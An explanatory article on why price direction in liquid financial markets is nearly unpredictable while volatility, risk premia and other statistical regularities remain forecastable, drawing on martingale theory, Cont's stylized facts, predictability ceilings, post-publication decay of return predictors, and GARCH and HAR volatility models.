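# What stays forecastable in competitive markets when price direction does not

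## What does it mean to say that price direction cannot be predicted?

In a financial market, people and firms buy and sell assets such as company shares, currencies or oil. An asset's price is whatever the latest buyer and seller agreed on. In a liquid market, where people can trade large amounts quickly and cheaply, thousands of participants try to predict the next price move and trade on their predictions. As a result, it is nearly impossible to predict whether the price will next go up or down. Economists often summarise this by calling prices unpredictable, but other things are much easier to forecast, such as how large next week's moves will be, what average reward investors earn for holding risky assets, or how often extreme losses occur. Researchers have begun to ask a similar question about populations of competing AI programs, whose averages may be easier to predict than the actions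 of any one member.

### What a forecast can aim at

Forecasters mostly work with returns, not prices. A return is the percentage change in a price over a stated period. Researchers usually prefer log returns, which *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) defines as rₜ = ln(Pₜ₊₁ / Pₜ), where Pₜ is the price at time t and the step from t to t+1 may be a minute, a day or a month. If a share goes from 100 to 102, its ordinary return is 2 percent and its log return is 1.98 percent. The two are nearly equal for small moves, and log returns are convenient because they add up over time, so a week's log return is the sum of its daily log returns.

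Tomorrow's return is uncertain, so a full forecast is a distribution that gives the probability of each possible return. The distribution is conditional when it takes into account everything the forecaster knows now. The conditional mean is the average of that distribution. The conditional variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the volatility, the usual measure of the size of price moves regardless of direction. A forecast can target the mean, the variance or the whole distribution, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

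If a share's return tomorrow follows a normal distribution with a conditional mean of 0.03 percent and a volatility of 1 percent, the share has about a 51 percent chance of rising. If volatility increases to 3 percent, that chance falls even closer to 50 percent, but the holder faces moves three times as large.

The direction of a return can be predictable even when its mean is zero. For example, a bet that loses one dollar nine times out of ten and wins nine dollars the tenth time has a mean of zero, but it usually loses. Over short periods, the returns of most liquid assets are roughly symmetric, so the difference between direction and mean rarely matters. "Direction cannot be predicted" is shorthand for a conditional mean return that stays very small relative to volatility.

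### A coin with a known stake

In an imaginary game, a player bets on one flip of a fair coin each day, winning the stake on heads and losing it on tails. Every morning the organiser announces the stake, which is one dollar on some days and three on others. The player then knows exactly how much money will change hands that day, but can't predict whether it will be a win or a loss.

In *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) writes a market return in the same form: rₜ₊₁ = σₜ × εₜ₊₁. The stake, σₜ, is known to the player at time t, and the flip, εₜ₊₁, has mean zero and variance one. The conditional mean of the return is therefore zero every day. The conditional variance is σₜ², which changes from day to day but is known in advance.

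The player's running total is an example of a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given present information, equals its present value:

E[Pₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = Pₜ

The martingale condition restricts only the average price change. It allows extreme moves, a varying spread of price changes, and long calm spells followed by rough ones. A random walk with independent steps is a special, stricter case. People often confuse the two and read evidence for a martingale as evidence that prices have no structure at all.

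A real share price is not quite a martingale, because investors expect some reward for bearing risk and the price therefore drifts upward on average. Pricing theory accounts for this by reweighting the probabilities to allow for risk, and Noguer i Alonso notes that the resulting theorem does not imply that the real-world mean return is zero. Whether a price is a martingale also depends on the observer's information. It can be one for someone who sees only public daily data but not for a dealer who watches orders arrive.

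### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

The standard first test for predictable direction is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own past:

autocorrelation at lag k = corr(rₜ, rₜ₊ₖ)

The autocorrelation of returns runs from −1 to 1. At a lag of one day, a positive value means that rises tend to follow rises, and a negative value means that rises tend to follow falls. If the autocorrelation at a lag of k days is zero, no straight-line rule based on one day's return helps to forecast the return k days later.

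Independence is a much stronger condition. Two returns are independent only if knowing one changes nothing about the distribution of the other, including its spread. Suppose that stakes in the coin game come in runs, so that each day's stake equals the previous day's with probability 0.9. The autocorrelation of the player's results is zero at every lag, because the coin is fair whatever happened before. But the autocorrelation of their absolute size is 0.8 from one day to the next and still about 0.33 after five days, so the results are dependent even though they are uncorrelated.

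Market returns behave in much this way. Cont reports that the autocorrelation of returns is typically insignificant at lags from a few minutes to a month, while that of absolute returns stays positive for several weeks and decays slowly. In *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions*, Larralde and Mota Navarro (2025) use a model that is essentially the coin game with a stake that varies at random. The stake corresponds to volatility, and returns are independent once the volatility is given. The paper measures the spread of volatilities in one-minute data for the S&P 500 index, Apple and Paramount shares, and Bitcoin, and uses it to derive the expected shape of the distribution of returns over longer intervals. The data matched this shape well for intervals of five minutes and up in the stocks, and of 90 minutes and up in Bitcoin. This tests the shape of the distribution, not whether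 anyone can predict the sign of a return, but it shows how much of the behaviour of returns the simple model can reproduce.

Zero autocorrelation does not by itself establish that the mean is unpredictable. If an asset tends to rise after any large move, up or down, and to fall after any small one, its direction is forecastable from the size of the last move. Yet a straight line fitted to each return against the previous one would be flat, because large gains and large losses both tend to be followed by a rise. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists "the conditional mean is nearly unforecastable" as the consequence of near-zero autocorrelation. That conclusion is too strong to draw from autocorrelation alone, and it needs support from tests of nonlinear relationships and other predictors.

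### Scoring a forecast

Such tests usually report an out-of-sample R-squared, the share of squared error that a forecast removes relative to a simple benchmark:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast) / (sum of squared errors of the benchmark)

"Out-of-sample" testing scores a forecast only on data that was not used to build it. This matters a lot in finance, where a flexible enough rule can always fit the noise in past data.

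Suppose an asset returns +1, −1, +2 and −2 percent on four days. A benchmark that always forecasts zero has squared errors of 1, 1, 4 and 4, a total of 10. A second set of forecasts, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, gets the sign right on three of the four days. Its squared errors total 9.24, which is 7.6 percent less than the benchmark's, so its R-squared is 7.6 percent. A third set, which forecasts +1 every day, has squared errors of 0, 4, 1 and 9, a total of 14, and an R-squared of minus 40 percent. Negative R-squared values are common in practice.

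If a coin flip wins or loses a fixed stake, a forecaster who calls it correctly with probability p, and sizes the forecast accordingly, achieves an R-squared of (2p − 1)². Being right 51 percent of the time therefore gives an R-squared of 0.04 percent, or four basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent).

### How much of the direction can anyone forecast?

Daily returns of liquid assets show very little autocorrelation. The textbook chapter *Temporal structure* plots it for the S&P 500 and Bitcoin, and almost every value other than the one at lag zero lies within the range expected by chance.

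A more searching test turns up something small. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets*, looked for momentum, the tendency of a price that has been rising to go on rising. They took 30 years of daily prices for 24 futures contracts (agreements to trade an asset at a later date) on share indices, interest rates, currencies and commodities. For each day they measured the strength φ of the recent trend, scaled so that a typical value is about 1, and fitted the next day's return with a curve. In units of the market's own daily volatility, the part due to the trend came out as

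0.0129 φ − 0.0062 φ³

Weak trends tend to continue. Beyond a strength of about 1.4, the cubic term outweighs the linear term and the expected move reverses, so a trend has usually ended by the time it is obvious on a chart. The out-of-sample R-squared for the next day was about 0.01 percent with a single trend horizon and about 0.04 percent with ten horizons combined. That is equivalent to predicting the direction correctly 50.5 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

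The curve peaks at about 0.7 percent of a day's volatility. For a market that moves 1 percent a day, this is 0.007 percent of the price, roughly one and a half times the smallest possible price change in S&P 500 futures. A trader who paid even modest costs every day would keep none of this gain. Professional trend followers hold positions for longer and spread them over many markets. Safari and Schmidhuber calculate that the effect is just large enough to explain these traders' historical Sharpe ratios of around 1, where the Sharpe ratio is average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. The effect also seems to be fading. They estimate that the tendency of weak trends to persist reaches zero between 2010 and 2030, probably because so much money is now invested to exploit it.

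The same study found that trends persist over horizons from a few hours to a few years, and that prices tend to reverse over shorter and longer ones. Reversal within minutes is partly mechanical. A market has a bid price, at which one can sell, and a slightly higher ask price, at which one can buy. Trades occur at both, so the recorded price moves back and forth even when nothing about the asset has changed. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, measured the effect of this "bid-ask bounce" in large American shares. The autocorrelation from one trade to the next was between −0.25 and −0.5, far stronger than is usual in daily data. In one-minute returns it was weak, and after about eight minutes it was hard to tell from noise. An ordinary trader cannot profit from the bounce, because they buy at the ask and sell at the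 bid, and so pay the gap between the two.

Direction is much more forecastable over seconds than over days. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022) used records of trades and quotes to study the predictability of American shares. IR Magazine reported that they predicted direction over the next five seconds with 63 percent accuracy. For a bet that wins or loses a fixed amount, that accuracy would give an R-squared of nearly 7 percent, well over a hundred times the best daily figure above. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues also found that predictability improves when data arrive even milliseconds sooner, and they estimated the value of each millisecond gained. The advantage therefore belongs mainly to firms with very fast connections, and each forecast concerns a price move so small that trading costs can easily exceed it.

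The claim that price direction cannot be predicted is only approximately true, and only for liquid assets, at horizons of a day or so, for people with public information, and after trading costs.

### Cont's list of regularities

Some features of returns other than their direction can be forecast. In *Empirical properties of asset returns* (2001), the mathematician Rama Cont listed eleven "stylized facts", statistical patterns that decades of research had found in many markets and that any realistic model of returns should reproduce. Cont drew on many separate studies, and no single asset had been tested for all eleven. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tested them all on one set of shares, the 30 companies of the Dow Jones index, using every reported trade on 103 trading days between October 2018 and March 2019.

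| Regularity | Meaning | Found in the Dow 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of autocorrelation | Past returns give almost no linear help in forecasting later ones, beyond about 20 minutes | Yes |
| Heavy tails | Extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Large falls occur without equally large rises | No |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Returns over longer periods look closer to normal | Yes |
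| Intermittency | Variability comes in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Large moves tend to follow large moves | Yes |
| Conditional heavy tails | Some excess of extremes remains after adjusting for volatility | Yes |
| Slow decay in absolute returns | The autocorrelation of the size of moves fades slowly | Yes |
| Leverage effect | Volatility tends to be higher when returns are negative | No |
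| Volume/volatility correlation | Heavy trading and large moves go together | Yes by the clock, not trade by trade |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Coarse measures of volatility predict fine ones better than the reverse | No |

None of the eleven predicts whether the next return will be positive or negative. Most concern the size of moves, as do most of those that still held after a drastic change in how markets work. The typical gap between trades in Dow shares fell from about 23 seconds in the mid-1990s to under a thousandth of a second in the new sample.

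The three failures should be read cautiously because the test used single shares, within the trading day, over five months. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues cite earlier work that found the leverage effect in daily prices, more strongly for indices than for single shares, and gain/loss asymmetry in indices but not in their member shares. These patterns may well be features of whole markets and longer horizons, in which case a model of one share over one afternoon need not reproduce them.

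A more basic objection is to how researchers estimate an autocorrelation from one price history. They slide a window along the data and average, which assumes that the statistical behaviour of returns stays the same over time. *Martingales, the Efficient Market Hypothesis, and Spurious Stylized Facts* (2007) argues that it does not, and that the averaging can produce spurious patterns. Cont had already considered a similar objection to the slow decay in the autocorrelation of absolute returns. He accepted that shifting conditions can imitate long memory, and that extreme returns make sample autocorrelations unreliable, but he thought it highly unlikely that unstructured change would produce such a similar pattern across asset classes and periods. His reply is persuasive on whether clustering exists, but less helpful on exactly how fast it fades, because those estimates depend much more on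 the method.

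## Why does competition remove forecasts of direction but not of size?

A forecast that a share will rise gives everyone who believes it a reason to buy, and their buying raises the price. A forecast that the share will move a long way in either direction gives them no reason to buy or sell it. This difference explains most of why competition removes forecasts of direction but not of size.

### How trading uses up a forecast

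If a share trades at 100 and a few well-funded traders have good reason to expect 103 tomorrow, they buy, and sellers who notice the demand raise their asking prices. At 101 the expected gain is still about 2 percent, so the traders keep buying. They stop a little below 103, where the remaining gain no longer covers trading costs and the risk of being wrong. Their forecast was correct, but their buying made the rise happen today instead of tomorrow. Anyone who forecasts 103 after that has almost no rise left to predict, because the price is already close to it. If the traders had expected a fall, they would have sold the share, or sold it short (sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less), and the price would have dropped at once.

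*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* applies the same argument to the whole stock market. Investors who think stocks have an unusual advantage over bonds quickly move money into stocks, which pushes stock prices up and eliminates the advantage. This can happen even if most people forecast badly, as long as enough money follows the forecasts that are right. The next price change then depends mainly on news that nobody has yet, which can be better or worse than expected.

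Now suppose a court will rule on the company's main patent tomorrow. Traders are sure the ruling will move the share price by 10 percent, but they have no idea which way. Someone who buys at 100 is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, and so is someone who sells short. The expected profit is zero for both, and would still be zero if the expected move were 30 percent. Since the forecast gives traders no reason to buy or sell the share, it doesn't move the price. The ruling will still move the price by 10 percent even if every trader knows the forecast.

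Forecasts of size have some effect on today's price, because people who dislike risk want to hold less of a share when it becomes riskier. Their selling lowers the price until the average return is high enough to persuade somebody to hold the share. This changes the price before the ruling but does not prevent the large move when the ruling comes.

### Betting on size with options

Traders who want to profit from a volatility forecast can use options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date, and a put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price. Buying one of each with a fixed price of 100 is called a straddle, and it pays the difference between 100 and the share's final price, whichever way the share has moved. If the share starts at 100 and its returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the average payout is about 0.8 times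 the volatility in percent. A one-month straddle then pays about 3.2 on average if monthly volatility is 4 percent, and about 6.4 if it is 8 percent.

A trader who expects 8 percent volatility will buy straddles at 3.2, and as others with the same forecast buy too, the price rises towards 6.4. Competition has put the volatility forecast into the option price, just as it put the forecast of 103 into the share price. Practitioners work backwards from an option's price to the volatility that would justify it, which they call implied volatility.

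The share's own volatility remains as predictable as before. When traders buy a share that they expect to rise, they change the gap between today's price and tomorrow's, which is what they were forecasting. When they buy a straddle, they change the price of the straddle, but their forecast was about the share. The share will still move by about as much as they expected, and now anyone can read the forecast off the option price. The profit on the straddle has become hard to predict, since it depends on whether volatility turns out higher or lower than the forecast.

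Options trading can affect a share's volatility, because dealers who sell options often trade the share to limit their own risk, which can dampen or amplify its moves. But this doesn't push volatility towards being unpredictable in the way that buying a share pushes its expected gain towards zero.

### Four reasons a regularity can last

A pattern can persist in a competitive market because no simple position would exploit it, and this reason applies to most of the patterns on Cont's list. A pattern can also last because its profits compensate people for bearing risk, because exploiting it costs too much, or because competition itself produces it.

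Shares have earned more than safe government debt on average, and the usual explanation is that investors are paid for taking risk. Nearly every investor knows about the difference, but it hasn't disappeared, because collecting it means accepting the chance of heavy losses. The economist John Cochrane argued in 1999 that if a high average return reflects risk, publicity will not lead investors to change their portfolios, so the return will remain. McLean and Pontiff (2016) test this prediction, among others, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* It is harder to establish how large such rewards are and whether anyone can forecast them.

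The costs of exploiting a pattern include the gap between buying and selling prices, the fee for borrowing shares to sell short, and the tendency of a large order to move the price against the trader. The trader also takes on risk unrelated to the pattern. Someone who correctly thinks a small company is 5 percent too cheap can still lose 30 percent if its factory burns down, and will therefore buy too little to correct the price.

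Statistical uncertainty also limits arbitrage. *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (2023) compares traders who know how returns are generated with traders who have to estimate this from data. It shows that the Sharpe ratio theoretically available to the first group can grow without limit while the ratio the second group can achieve stays bounded. Some mispricing may survive because nobody can distinguish it from noise. By a rough calculation, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.3 needs about 44 years of data before its average return can be expected to be two standard errors above zero, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

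Competition creates patterns when traders enforce a relation between prices. If the same share trades in two cities, traders can buy it where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps the two prices close together. Competition also keeps the autocorrelation of returns near zero. McLean and Pontiff found a less obvious pattern in trading strategies based on published research. Once a strategy had appeared in a journal, its returns became more correlated with those of other published strategies and less correlated with those of strategies not yet published, probably because the same funds had begun to trade all the published ones together.

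### A ceiling on predictability

Competition only has to reduce the predictability of returns until the remaining profit isn't worth the risk and expense. This makes it possible to estimate how much predictability can remain.

Take an asset whose return r has mean zero and variance σ². Each period a trader makes a forecast x, which accounts for a share R² of that variance, and takes a position of size x. The return equals the forecast plus an error unrelated to it, so:

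average profit = E[x × r] = E[x²] = R² × σ²

volatility of profit ≈ √E[x²] × σ = √R² × σ²

Dividing the first line by the second gives a Sharpe ratio of about √R² per period, so R-squared roughly equals the squared Sharpe ratio that a trader could earn from the forecast. The same relationship holds in the coin game. Someone who calls the flip correctly 51 percent of the time earns an average of 2 cents per dollar staked, with a volatility of about a dollar. The Sharpe ratio per flip is therefore 0.02, and its square, 0.04 percent, is the R-squared of the forecast.

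If competition prevents anyone from earning more than a certain Sharpe ratio, R-squared cannot be much higher than the square of that ratio. This ceiling is lower over shorter periods because average returns grow in proportion to time, while volatility grows only with the square root of time. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to 1/√12, or 0.29, per month and 1/√252, or 0.063, per trading day. Squaring these gives a ceiling of about 8 percent for monthly returns and 0.4 percent for daily ones. In the coin game, these ceilings correspond to calling about 64 percent of months or 53 percent of days correctly. Calling 60 percent of days correctly in a liquid market would imply an annual Sharpe ratio above 3.

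An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is generous for a forecast of a single market. Safari and Schmidhuber's best daily figure, an R-squared of 0.04 percent, implies a ratio of about 0.3. The ceiling applies to profits after trading costs, so R-squared can be much higher where those costs would use up the profit. If a trader could bet all day for a year, without trading costs, on five-second forecasts that were right 63 percent of the time, the coin-game arithmetic would give a Sharpe ratio in the hundreds.

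Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, derived a similar relation for an asset that also has a positive average return. Using a forecast can raise an investor's average portfolio return by a proportion of roughly R² divided by the asset's squared Sharpe ratio. In their American data since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio of stocks was 0.108, which is 1.2 percent when squared. A forecast based on the ratio of companies' smoothed earnings to their share prices had an out-of-sample R² of only 0.43 percent, but that was enough to raise the average return by about 36 percent, partly because the investor took more risk. Campbell and Thompson concluded that regressions with a large R² would be "too profitable to believe", although larger values are credible over longer horizons.

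The economist Stephen Ross derived a ceiling from people's dislike of risk instead of from an assumed Sharpe ratio:

R² ≤ γ² × (variance of the market's return)

Here γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how much return people will give up to avoid risk. In *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability*, Huang and Zhou (2017) calculate that the monthly ceiling is about 20 percent when γ is 10, a value at the high end of what economists consider plausible. With a γ of 5, which Ross considered large enough, the ceiling would be about 5 percent. According to Huang and Zhou, no known predictor consistently exceeds 5 percent at a monthly horizon.

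Huang and Zhou also derived much tighter limits on predictability under three leading theories of why the reward for risk changes over time, and the predictability in the data exceeded them. They take this as a reason to look for sources of risk that the theories leave out. Mispricing, or predictors that only looked good by chance, could also explain the excess.

Currency markets are a harder test for the ceiling. Levich and Potì (2008), in *Predictability and 'Good Deals' in Currency Markets*, studied daily exchange rates against the dollar from 1971 to 2006. With a γ of 5, the ceiling averaged about 0.25 percent. A regression of each day's return on the previous day's, fitted one year at a time, had an average R-squared of between 0.7 and 1 percent. Chance explains part of this gap, because a regression on 250 days of pure noise produces an R-squared of about 0.4 percent. After allowing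 for sampling error, they found clear violations in only 5 of 17 combinations of currency and period, although almost every currency exceeded a stricter ceiling, with γ at 2.5. They also found that realistic trading costs could account for much of the excess.

### How volatility makes direction slightly forecastable

Volatility forecasts contain a little information about direction as well. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold set out the connection in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (2006). Write next month's return as μ + σz, where μ is a constant positive mean, σ is a volatility that the forecaster knows in advance, and z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The return is positive whenever z is greater than −μ/σ, so:

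probability of a rise = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw is less than a. With a mean of 0.5 percent a month and a volatility of 4 percent, the chance of a rise is Φ(0.125), or 55.0 percent. If volatility doubles to 8 percent, it falls to Φ(0.0625), or 52.5 percent. The average return is the same in both months, but when returns are more widely spread, the average's small distance above zero makes less difference. If the mean were exactly zero, the chance of a rise would be 50 percent at any volatility.

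This is a very weak form of predictability. A rise is more likely than a fall in both calm and turbulent months, so someone who has to predict "up" or "down" does best by always predicting "up" and gains nothing from the volatility forecast. If calm and turbulent months are equally common, knowing which kind is coming reduces the variance of the up-or-down outcome by only about 0.06 percent. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that the usual tests, such as those that look for runs of rises, are unlikely to detect this predictability.

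Investors could still use the forecast by holding more shares in calm months, when the same average return comes with less risk. If enough did, they would bid up prices in those months and reduce the average return that follows. If the average return became fully proportional to volatility, μ/σ would be constant and the chance of a rise would stop varying.

The chance of a positive return also depends on the horizon. Over a single day, it is 51.1 percent in the calm case above and 50.5 percent in the turbulent one, because the mean return is tiny relative to the volatility. Over a year, the chances would be 66.7 and 58.6 percent if the calm or turbulence lasted, but neither usually does, and volatility forecasts for a whole year are much less useful for predicting which case will apply. Christoffersen and Diebold therefore expect the sign of returns to be predictable at intermediate horizons,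 but not at daily or annual ones.

The evidence from real markets is weaker than the theory. *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics* (Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea on 17 national stock indices and three regional or world ones. It forecast the chance of a rise over one, two and three months between 1994 and mid-2004, and compared these forecasts with a baseline that used the past frequency of rises. The new forecasts beat the baseline in just under half of the cases, and always by very little, when measured by the average distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall). They did worse on squared distance.

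The squared measure is the better guide because forecasters can improve their score on the distance measure by exaggerating. When the true chance of a rise is 55 percent, the expected distance from the outcome is 0.495 for a forecast of 55 percent but 0.45 for a forecast of 100 percent. For the United States, the squared score improved by 3 to 4 percent at two and three months but not at one month, as the theory would suggest. But the forecasts' relative performance was better at three months than at one in only a little over a third of all the markets.

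Christoffersen and colleagues' forecasts beat the baseline on absolute distance in the calmest third of periods, everywhere except Japan and the Far East index, but did worse than the baseline in the most turbulent third. The formula predicts this pattern, but they sorted the periods by the volatility that actually occurred, which nobody knew beforehand. Share prices also tend to fall when volatility is high, so the calm periods probably contained more rises than usual, which would favour any model that gave a rise a higher chance than the baseline did.

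### What happens after a predictor is published

If trading removes forecasts of direction, a forecasting rule should become less profitable once many people know about it. McLean and Pontiff tested this on 97 characteristics of companies and their shares that had appeared, in 80 academic studies, to predict which shares would outperform. For each, they calculated the return from buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

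The predictors' average return was 0.582 percent a month during the original study periods, 0.402 percent between the end of those periods and publication (nearly five years on average), and 0.264 percent after publication. McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with its own earlier record and estimated that returns were 26 percent lower between the original period and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

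McLean and Pontiff used the timing of the declines to separate three explanations. The first is data mining, in which researchers try many rules and report the best, which tend to be partly lucky. Returns due to luck should vanish as soon as the original period ends, whether or not anyone publishes. A reward for risk should survive publication, for Cochrane's reason. Mispricing should shrink as traders learn about it. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent decline as an upper limit on the effect of luck, since some traders had probably read early drafts, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to trading by people who had learned of the research.

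Other evidence supports their account. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers focused more on those with low predicted returns. A general decline in profits over time can't fully explain the drop after publication, because McLean and Pontiff still estimated a 53 percent fall when they removed the average change across all the strategies in each month.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, use data mining to offer a rival interpretation. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory, and kept those that had predicted returns well during the same periods as about 200 published predictors. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their original returns and the mined ones 51 percent, and the two groups declined at a similar speed.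 Since mechanically selected ratios also fade like this, publication may not be why the published ones fade.

But luck doesn't explain the whole decline either. Chen and colleagues also looked at the accounting measures that would have seemed most promising in 1980. The returns on these measures did not shrink on average between 1981 and 2004, whereas lucky results should have faded immediately. After 2004 they fell to about 40 percent of their original level. Researchers have linked the later decline in such returns to the internet and to traders learning from academic work, both of which intensify competition. The mined ratios are also an imperfect comparison group for the published research, because many reflect the same themes, such as company investment and share issuance. Funds that trade on the published version of a theme could erode the returns on the mined version too.

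The results give less support to the idea that these patterns are rewards for risk. The original papers attributed only 18 percent of the published predictors to risk and 59 percent to mispricing. The predictors attributed to risk should have lasted best, but after the original period they did no better than data-mined ratios, and possibly worse. Either the researchers had mistaken mispricing for risk, or the risks had changed.

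Trading costs help explain why the returns did not disappear altogether. The 0.264 percent a month that remained after publication is a little over 3 percent a year before costs. McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell less in strategies that relied on illiquid shares and shares with a lot of company-specific risk, which are the most expensive to exploit.

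## How well can volatility be forecast?

Trading on volatility forecasts does not make volatility less predictable, so the accuracy of the forecasts depends mainly on how regular volatility is and how well forecasters can measure it. Good models explain about half of the variation in next-day variance for major currencies and large shares, whereas the best daily direction forecasts explain about 0.04 percent of the variation in returns. Volatility forecasts fail mostly when a calm market suddenly turns turbulent.

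### ARCH and GARCH

The simplest volatility forecast is the standard deviation of the past month's daily returns. It weights the last 22 trading days equally and ignores earlier ones. A large fall therefore raises the forecast at once and keeps it high for 22 trading days. The forecast then drops suddenly when the fall leaves the calculation, even if nothing has happened in the market that day.

In 1982 the economist Robert Engle proposed estimating the weights from the data instead. His model is called ARCH, for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which means roughly that the variance changes over time and its own past helps to forecast it. Tim Bollerslev generalised the model in 1986 as GARCH. In the most common version, GARCH(1,1), tomorrow's variance forecast is a weighted average of the long-run average variance, the variance forecast for today, and today's squared return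 (Engle 2001, *GARCH 101*).

hₜ₊₁ = (1 − α − β) × V + α × rₜ² + β × hₜ

Here V is the long-run variance, hₜ is the forecast for day t, and rₜ is the unexpected part of that day's return, which is nearly all of it. For daily data, Engle gives typical weights of 0.08 on the squared return, 0.90 on the previous forecast and 0.02 on the long-run variance.

Suppose that a market's normal volatility is 1 percent a day, so that V is 1 when returns are in percent, and that today's forecast was also 1. The market then falls by 4 percent. The new forecast is

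0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20

Taking the square root gives an expected volatility for tomorrow of about 1.48 percent, up from 1 percent. A 4 percent gain would have had the same effect, because squaring the return removes its sign.

The formula also shows how quickly the effect should fade. Tomorrow's squared return will on average equal tomorrow's variance, so in forecasts further ahead α and β multiply the same number, and the expected variance keeps 98 percent of its excess over the long-run level each day. The excess starts at 1.20, and since 0.98 multiplied by itself 34 times is about 0.5, half of it is gone after 34 trading days. Expected volatility is then about 1.26 percent. In practice, each new return changes the forecast. If the market moves only 0.5 percent on the day after the fall, the forecast immediately drops to 1.42 percent. Forecasts for dates many months ahead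 are always close to the long-run average, so the model adds little to that average as a forecast of next year's volatility.

Statisticians usually choose the parameters by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed returns most probable. Engle did this for a portfolio of American shares and government bonds over the ten years to March 2000, and his estimates imply that half of any excess variance disappears in about 38 days. The autocorrelation of the portfolio's squared returns was 0.21 at a lag of one day and still 0.08 at fifteen. After he divided each return by its forecast volatility, the one-day autocorrelation fell to 0.005, and no significant autocorrelation remained at any lag. The model had therefore captured almost all the clustering, although he tested it on the same data he had used to fit it.

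GARCH(1,1) gives rises and falls equal weight, but in broad share and bond indices a fall tends to raise later volatility more than an equal rise does. Several variants allow for this by giving falls more weight.

### Why accurate forecasts scored badly

In the 1990s many researchers found that GARCH models fitted past data well but seemed to forecast poorly. The usual test compared each day's variance forecast with that day's squared return. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, ran this test on the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the Japanese yen. They estimated the model on five years of daily returns and forecast the variance for each of the next 260 weekdays. Regressing the squared returns on the forecasts gave an R-squared of 4.7 percent for the mark and 2.6 percent for the yen. This measure does not penalise forecasts that are consistently too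 high or too low. Other studies had reported similar figures, and some economists concluded that the models had little practical use.

Andersen and Bollerslev argued that the problem was the test. Nobody can observe a day's true variance, and the squared return, which equals it on average, is a very noisy measure. If daily volatility is exactly 1 percent and returns are normally distributed, the variance is always 1, but the squared return is below 0.25 on 38 percent of days and above 4 on nearly 5 percent. A market that drops 3 percent in the morning and fully recovers by the close has a squared daily return of zero, even though the day was turbulent.

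This noise limits the score of even a perfect forecast. If h is the true variance and the return is √h times a standard normal draw, then

R² = Var(h) / Var(r²) = (E[h²] − E[h]²) / (3E[h²] − E[h]²)

which is always less than one third. For a GARCH(1,1) model that is exactly right, the ratio works out as α² / (1 − β² − 2αβ). With the weights in the example above, this is about 14 percent. With the weights that Andersen and Bollerslev estimated, it is 6.4 percent for the mark and 9.6 percent for the yen. The mark forecasts came fairly close to that limit. The yen forecasts were well below it, perhaps partly because the model ignored the extra volatility that follows weekends and holidays.

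Realised variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals during the day, is a better measure because a morning fall and an afternoon recovery both add to it instead of cancelling out. Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a million days of prices from a continuous-time version of their model, in which they knew the true variance. They then scored the same daily GARCH forecasts against realised variance computed over shorter and shorter intervals.

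| Yardstick for the day's variance | R-squared, mark | R-squared, yen |
|---|---|---|
| One daily return, squared | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Three eight-hour returns | 15.1% | 19.8% |
| 24 hourly returns | 38.3% | 41.9% |
| 288 five-minute returns | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| True variance | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so all the improvement comes from better measurement. Andersen and Bollerslev then used real five-minute exchange rates and again concluded that the daily models explain about half of the variation in variance.

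More frequent prices make estimates of volatility more precise, but a more precise estimate of the average return takes more years of data. Log returns add up, so the average daily return over a year depends only on the first and last prices, and recording more prices in between doesn't change it.

The bounce between bid and ask prices inflates realised variance when it is calculated from returns over a few seconds, which is one reason researchers often use five-minute returns. For shares, realised variance also usually leaves out price changes between one day's close and the next day's opening.

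### Forecasting from three averages

Once researchers could measure each day's variance fairly well, they could forecast it with an ordinary regression. Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, proposed the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which uses averages of realised variance over the last day, week and month:

RVₜ₊₁ = β₀ + β₁ × RV(day) + β₂ × RV(week) + β₃ × RV(month) + error

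Corsi based HAR on the idea that some traders react to daily changes and others to weekly or monthly ones. The model also addresses a weakness of GARCH(1,1), in which excess variance always fades at the same rate, whereas actual volatility tends to fall quickly at first and then much more slowly. Corsi's simulations show that HAR can imitate this pattern, even though it uses only the past month of data and so has no true long memory.

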